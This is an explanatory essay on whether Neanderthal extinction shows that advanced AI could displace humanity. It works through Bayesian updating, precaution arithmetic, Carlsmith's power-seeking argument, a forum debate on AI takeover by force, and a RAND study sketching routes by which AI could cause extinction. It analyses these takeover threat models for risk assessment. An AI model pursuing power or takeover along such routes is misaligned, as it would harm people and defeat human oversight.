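The Neanderthals can stand behind any of three claims, each stronger than the one before:

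- A capable, tool-using human population can vanish.
- Such a population can vanish while a rival spreads.
- Such a population can vanish because of the rival.

The hominin cases show that a capable lineage can disappear. Neanderthals were capable by any reasonable standard, and no distinct Neanderthal population exists today. Some Neanderthal groups had vanished even before *Homo sapiens* settled in Europe. Fotiadou and colleagues found that a Neanderthal population from southwestern France spread across the continent and largely replaced the earlier Neanderthal maternal lines.

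The second claim is also secure because it requires only that the two events coincided. *Q&A: Where did the Neanderthals go?* suggests that many factors probably contributed to the extinction, but notes that the decline "conspicuously coincides" with the movement of modern humans into Europe and Asia.

The AI argument usually needs the third claim. If the Neanderthals would have died out anyway, their extinction is evidence of the risks facing small populations and has little to do with rivals. The evidence on cause favours *Homo sapiens* as one contributor, but specialists still dispute this. Vaesen, Dusseldorp and Brandt (2021), in *An emerging consensus in palaeoanthropology*, surveyed 216 researchers and found that most regarded demography as the principal cause, with no such agreement about other explanations. *Living on the edge* instead describes competition with *Homo sapiens* as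 the most commonly accepted hypothesis. The two explanations are compatible, but a survey of opinion cannot prove that *Homo sapiens* played a role.

*Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity*, a 2019 paper by Krist Vaesen's team, presents a model in which Neanderthals die out without any rival. It points out that even Kolodny and Feldman's model of replacement by chance assumes that Neanderthals and modern humans competed for the same habitats. The 2019 model shows that extinction was possible without this competition, but not that it happened that way. *Genetic diversity of late Neanderthals in northwestern Europe* offers mild evidence against inbreeding as the main cause. It compared early and late Neanderthals on three measures of harmful mutations and found no significant difference, though with so few genomes it could have missed a modest increase.

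This uncertainty carries over to the conclusion. Someone who is 80 percent sure that *Homo sapiens* helped cause the Neanderthals' extinction can be only 80 percent sure that their extinction is an existence proof of the third claim.

A defender could switch to cases with a better-established cause, such as the dodo. Richards and colleagues, who are sceptical about AI causing human extinction, accept that humans have caused the extinction of less intelligent species. But dodos didn't make tools or plan ahead, so they are a poor stand-in for humanity. The Neanderthals are a much closer match in intelligence, but the cause of their disappearance is less certain, and no known case has both a close match and a certain cause.

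### Existence proofs of coexistence

If one disappearance refutes the claim that "this cannot happen to us", then by the same reasoning one long coexistence shows that two hominin lineages can last together. *Paranthropus boisei* and *Homo erectus* coexisted for about half a million years and probably used the same lakeshores. The Neanderthals lived on for more than 150,000 years after their first known contact with our lineage.

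kpurens adds two examples involving other animals. Far fewer large animals died out in Africa, where they had evolved alongside humans, than on other continents, and dogs have formed a close partnership with people that benefits both.

The extinction of *P. boisei*, *H. erectus* and the Neanderthals doesn't make the coexistence cases count for less, because the relevant question is whether one party caused the other's extinction. There is no evidence that *H. erectus* caused the extinction of *P. boisei*, and the half a million years they coexisted is longer than *Homo sapiens* has existed.

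Existence proofs can refute both "humans will certainly be safe" and "humans will certainly be displaced", but few people hold either view. Most of the disagreement is about probabilities between the two, and a single case can't settle the disagreement unless people bring other beliefs to it.

### From a possibility to a probability

Suppose for now that the third claim is true and that the AI case is comparable. How far one observed loss should raise the estimate for the next case depends on what someone believed beforehand and how firmly. Statisticians often represent such a belief with a *beta distribution*, written Beta(a, b). It works as if the person had already seen *a* losses and *b* survivals. The estimated chance of a loss is

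a ÷ (a + b)

and each new loss adds one to *a*. Laplace's rule of succession starts from Beta(1, 1), which spreads belief evenly over all rates. One loss then raises the estimate from 50 percent to 2 ÷ 3, or 67 percent. Someone who starts from Beta(1, 99) has a firm estimate of 1 percent, and one loss raises it only to 2 ÷ 101, or about 2 percent.

The table adds two people who also start at 1 percent but hold the belief less firmly.

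| Starting belief | Before any case | After 1 loss | After 8 losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1), evenly spread | 50% | 67% | 90% |
| Beta(1, 99), firm | 1% | 2% | 8% |
| Beta(0.1, 9.9), less firm | 1% | 10% | 45% |
| Beta(0.01, 0.99), barely held | 1% | 51% | 89% |

Three of the four people begin with the same estimate, but after one loss their estimates range from 2 to 51 percent. The person with the firm belief would need to see 98 independent losses, and no survivals, to reach 50 percent.

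An existence proof can greatly raise a low estimate if the estimate was low because the person thought the outcome impossible. Suppose someone is 90 percent sure that a rival can never end an intelligent population, and has no idea how often it happens if it is possible. Their estimate is 10 percent of 50 percent, or 5 percent. One sound case rules out impossibility and raises the estimate to 67 percent. This helps to explain why Bostrom's single example can be persuasive.

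A firm low estimate needs a basis, however. *Red teaming existential risk from AI* reports that critics of longtermism, the view that protecting the distant future is a key moral priority, have noted that the base rate for human extinction is zero. The post calls this only mild comfort. Humans have survived for about 300,000 years, but never alongside machines more capable than themselves, so that record doesn't count as 99 relevant survivals. Good evidence that developers can control their systems' goals would be a better reason for a firm low estimate. Someone with good evidence that AI systems will seek power and that people can't stop them could justify a high estimate without the Neanderthals. In both cases, the estimate depends mostly on beliefs about AI.

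### Carlsmith's reservations

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, calls the argument from humans' dominance over other species "suggestive, but far from airtight". Chimpanzees are more intelligent than mice, for example, but never controlled their fate. Human control over other species also has limits, and intelligence may not be the best explanation for it, since a single human without help or education would plausibly do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. AI Impacts also questions which abilities matter, because a calculator is better than any human at sums but doesn't dominate humans.

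Carlsmith's main reservation is that chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people will be able to control much of how they build AI. He adds that this control may still not be enough to produce the outcome they want. He still sees the comparison as a reason for extreme caution, and describes creating agents much more intelligent than humans as "playing with fire". In *Gentleness and the artificial Other*, Carlsmith (2024) calls the second species argument an "intuition pump", a thought experiment meant to make a conclusion feel plausible, and says he often uses it when he has only two sentences to explain AI risk.

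His probability comes from a different argument, which has six premises: (1) by 2070, it will be possible and affordable to build AI systems that plan, understand power and outperform people at important tasks; (2) there will be strong incentives to build them; (3) systems that don't seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than ones that do but are still attractive to use; (4) some of the faulty systems will seek power on a large scale; (5) this will permanently disempower nearly all of humanity; and (6) the result will be an existential catastrophe. He put the chance that all six are true at about 5 percent in 2021 and raised it to more than 10 percent in 2022. None of the premises is about another species, so a discovery about Neanderthals would change the estimate little.

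Philosophers dispute these premises directly. Some AI researchers have tried to prove mathematically that agents with a wide variety of goals would seek power. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* raises five challenges to such results and applies them to two models, published in 2015 and 2021. If the challenges succeed, the case for AI risk loses some of its support, and the extinction of the Neanderthals can't replace that support.

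### "Sometimes" and "by default"

In July 2024, a forum discussion of Carlsmith's post *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* turned to the Neanderthals. Matthew Barnett argued that even a powerful AI with alien goals would have reasons not to take over the world by force. It could lawfully sell its labour and buy what it wanted, while a war would be costly and might fail. He also expected AI systems to oppose each other, so coalitions of humans and AIs might fight other such coalitions.

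Erich Grunewald replied that most of this was also true of *Homo sapiens* and the Neanderthals. Violence was costly, the Neanderthals had every reason to fight back, and no single person commanded all the modern humans, who probably often fought among themselves. The Neanderthals went extinct anyway, in his view largely because of *Homo sapiens*. He added that AI systems might compete with people for land and energy, and might come to outnumber us and multiply faster. He called the analogy imperfect and inconclusive, and only one reason among several.

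This is a legitimate use of an existence proof. A single case in which all of Barnett's conditions held and the weaker party still disappeared would show that those conditions aren't enough to protect it. But Grunewald's example depends on the disputed third claim, and it probably doesn't meet Barnett's most important condition. Barnett's AI can get rich under laws that both sides accept, and there is no evidence that Neanderthals and modern humans shared laws or markets.

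In reply, Barnett accepted that a less intelligent population living beside a more intelligent one sometimes dies out through competition and violence. He rejected the stronger claim, which he said many people on the forum believe, that this happens by default unless the more intelligent population shares the other's values. He also considered the evidence that Neanderthals were less intelligent "rather weak". If he is right, their disappearance isn't a sound example even of the claim he accepted, although other species' extinctions may be.

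Barnett had already objected that the "by default" claim proves too much. If powerful agents with different values always had an incentive to take over violently, history should contain many more violent takeovers. He wrote that he fully shares his values with almost no one else on Earth, yet the rest of the world has not disempowered him. But people depend on each other and have roughly equal abilities, so peace among them is weaker evidence about what a far more capable party would do. In the same discussion, Owen Cotton-Barratt pointed out that the advantages of a peaceful takeover are little comfort to someone who objects to any takeover.

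### Other outcomes among powerful agents

Kiel Brennan-Marquez goes further than Barnett. In an essay for the same forum, he argues that an AI with goals unlike ours would most probably cooperate with people, avoid them or ignore them. Gelada monkeys, for example, let Ethiopian wolves roam among their young, which would be easy prey. Zoologists think the wolves keep other predators away and the monkeys help them find rodents. Criminal organisations usually find it cheaper to look for new markets than to destroy their competitors. People ignore most underwater life.

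He then argues that greater ability would make cooperation and avoidance easier, as well as killing, so there is no reason to expect catastrophes to become a larger share of outcomes. But the lack of a reason to expect a change is not evidence against one. Most species that people ignore rarely compete with people, so counting them makes peaceful outcomes look more common than they would be among rivals. He acknowledges that indifference has also destroyed rainforest species whose habitat people wanted.

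His examples prove that powerful agents can live beside weaker ones, but he needs further assumptions to conclude that they probably will. Someone who cites the Neanderthals to argue that they probably won't needs further assumptions too. He also counts domestication as a non-catastrophic outcome, because a Bengal cat no longer has to spend energy looking for food, but a reader who worries about human control of the future would count it as a loss.

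### When a possibility is enough to act on

People often act on possibilities they consider unlikely, and it can be reasonable to do so when the loss would be severe. Let *p* be the probability of the loss if nobody takes a given precaution, *r* the share of that risk the precaution removes, *L* the size of the loss and *C* the cost of the precaution. On a simple calculation, the precaution is worth taking if

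p × r × L > C

Suppose a precaution removes a tenth of the risk, and the loss it guards against would be 10,000 times as bad as the burden of taking it. The precaution is worthwhile if *p*, the probability of the loss, is above 0.1 percent. Someone who estimates *p* at 2 percent and someone who estimates it at 67 percent should both take it, so they don't need to agree on a rate. Now suppose halting AI development would be 1,000 times as burdensome as the precaution and would remove nine-tenths of the risk. A halt is worthwhile only if *p* is above about 11 percent, so these two people would reach opposite decisions.

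The case for acting early is stronger because the harm would be permanent. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025) defines existential risks to include both the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life and the permanent, drastic destruction of its potential. After a recoverable accident, people can count the damage, improve their estimate and take better precautions. They could not do this after their own extinction, so if they wait for a reliable rate, they may act too late.

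But an existence proof shows only that *p* is above zero. *p* could still be one in a billion, too low to justify even the cheap precaution in the example. People need at least a rough estimate of *p* to make a decision, and that has to come from other evidence.

Some people try to avoid this by treating the loss as infinite, so that any probability above zero outweighs every finite cost. Richards and colleagues compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because the punishment for not believing would be infinite. They object that the same reasoning would require everyone to become a monk, and governments to bomb data centres and outlaw the chips used for AI. Most AI researchers reject these conclusions, so Richards and colleagues infer that these researchers don't really accept the wager.

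The objection defeats an argument from mere possibility. The wager could also justify the opposite policy, since humanity might also die out from a disaster that advanced AI would have prevented. But the objection doesn't refute someone who, like Carlsmith, has argued for a probability of more than 10 percent. Richards and colleagues would reply that the true probability is extremely low, and the disagreement would again be about the size of *p*.

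Researchers can also look for an existence proof without using past species. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025), Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, describes such an attempt. His team hypothesised that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to find one. Some people would probably survive a nuclear war even if AI launched every warhead. A combination of engineered diseases might kill nearly everyone, but AI would still have to reach the communities that isolated themselves. A few hundred megatons of certain powerful greenhouse gases could make the whole planet uninhabitable. The team concluded that it would be very hard, but not impossible, for AI to cause human extinction.

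Vermeer lists four things an AI would need to cause human extinction, including the objective of doing so. If *Homo sapiens* did end the Neanderthals, it may have done so without any such aim, by occupying land that Neanderthals would otherwise have resettled. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* argues that an AI would not have to act quickly, because people who had lost control would probably never regain it. The Neanderthal case therefore gives some reason to consider slow displacement as well as deliberate attacks, although a few tens of thousands of Neanderthals were far easier to displace than eight billion humans would be.

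Vermeer's team could not rule out extinction, but he rejects shutting down AI development because people care a great deal about its likely benefits. He recommends reducing nuclear arsenals, restricting the most powerful greenhouse gases, monitoring more closely for pandemics and funding AI safety research. Most of these measures would be useful even if AI never threatened anyone, so they don't require a high estimate of *p*. Whether a shutdown would be justified does depend on that estimate, but the team tested only whether AI could cause extinction, not how likely that was.
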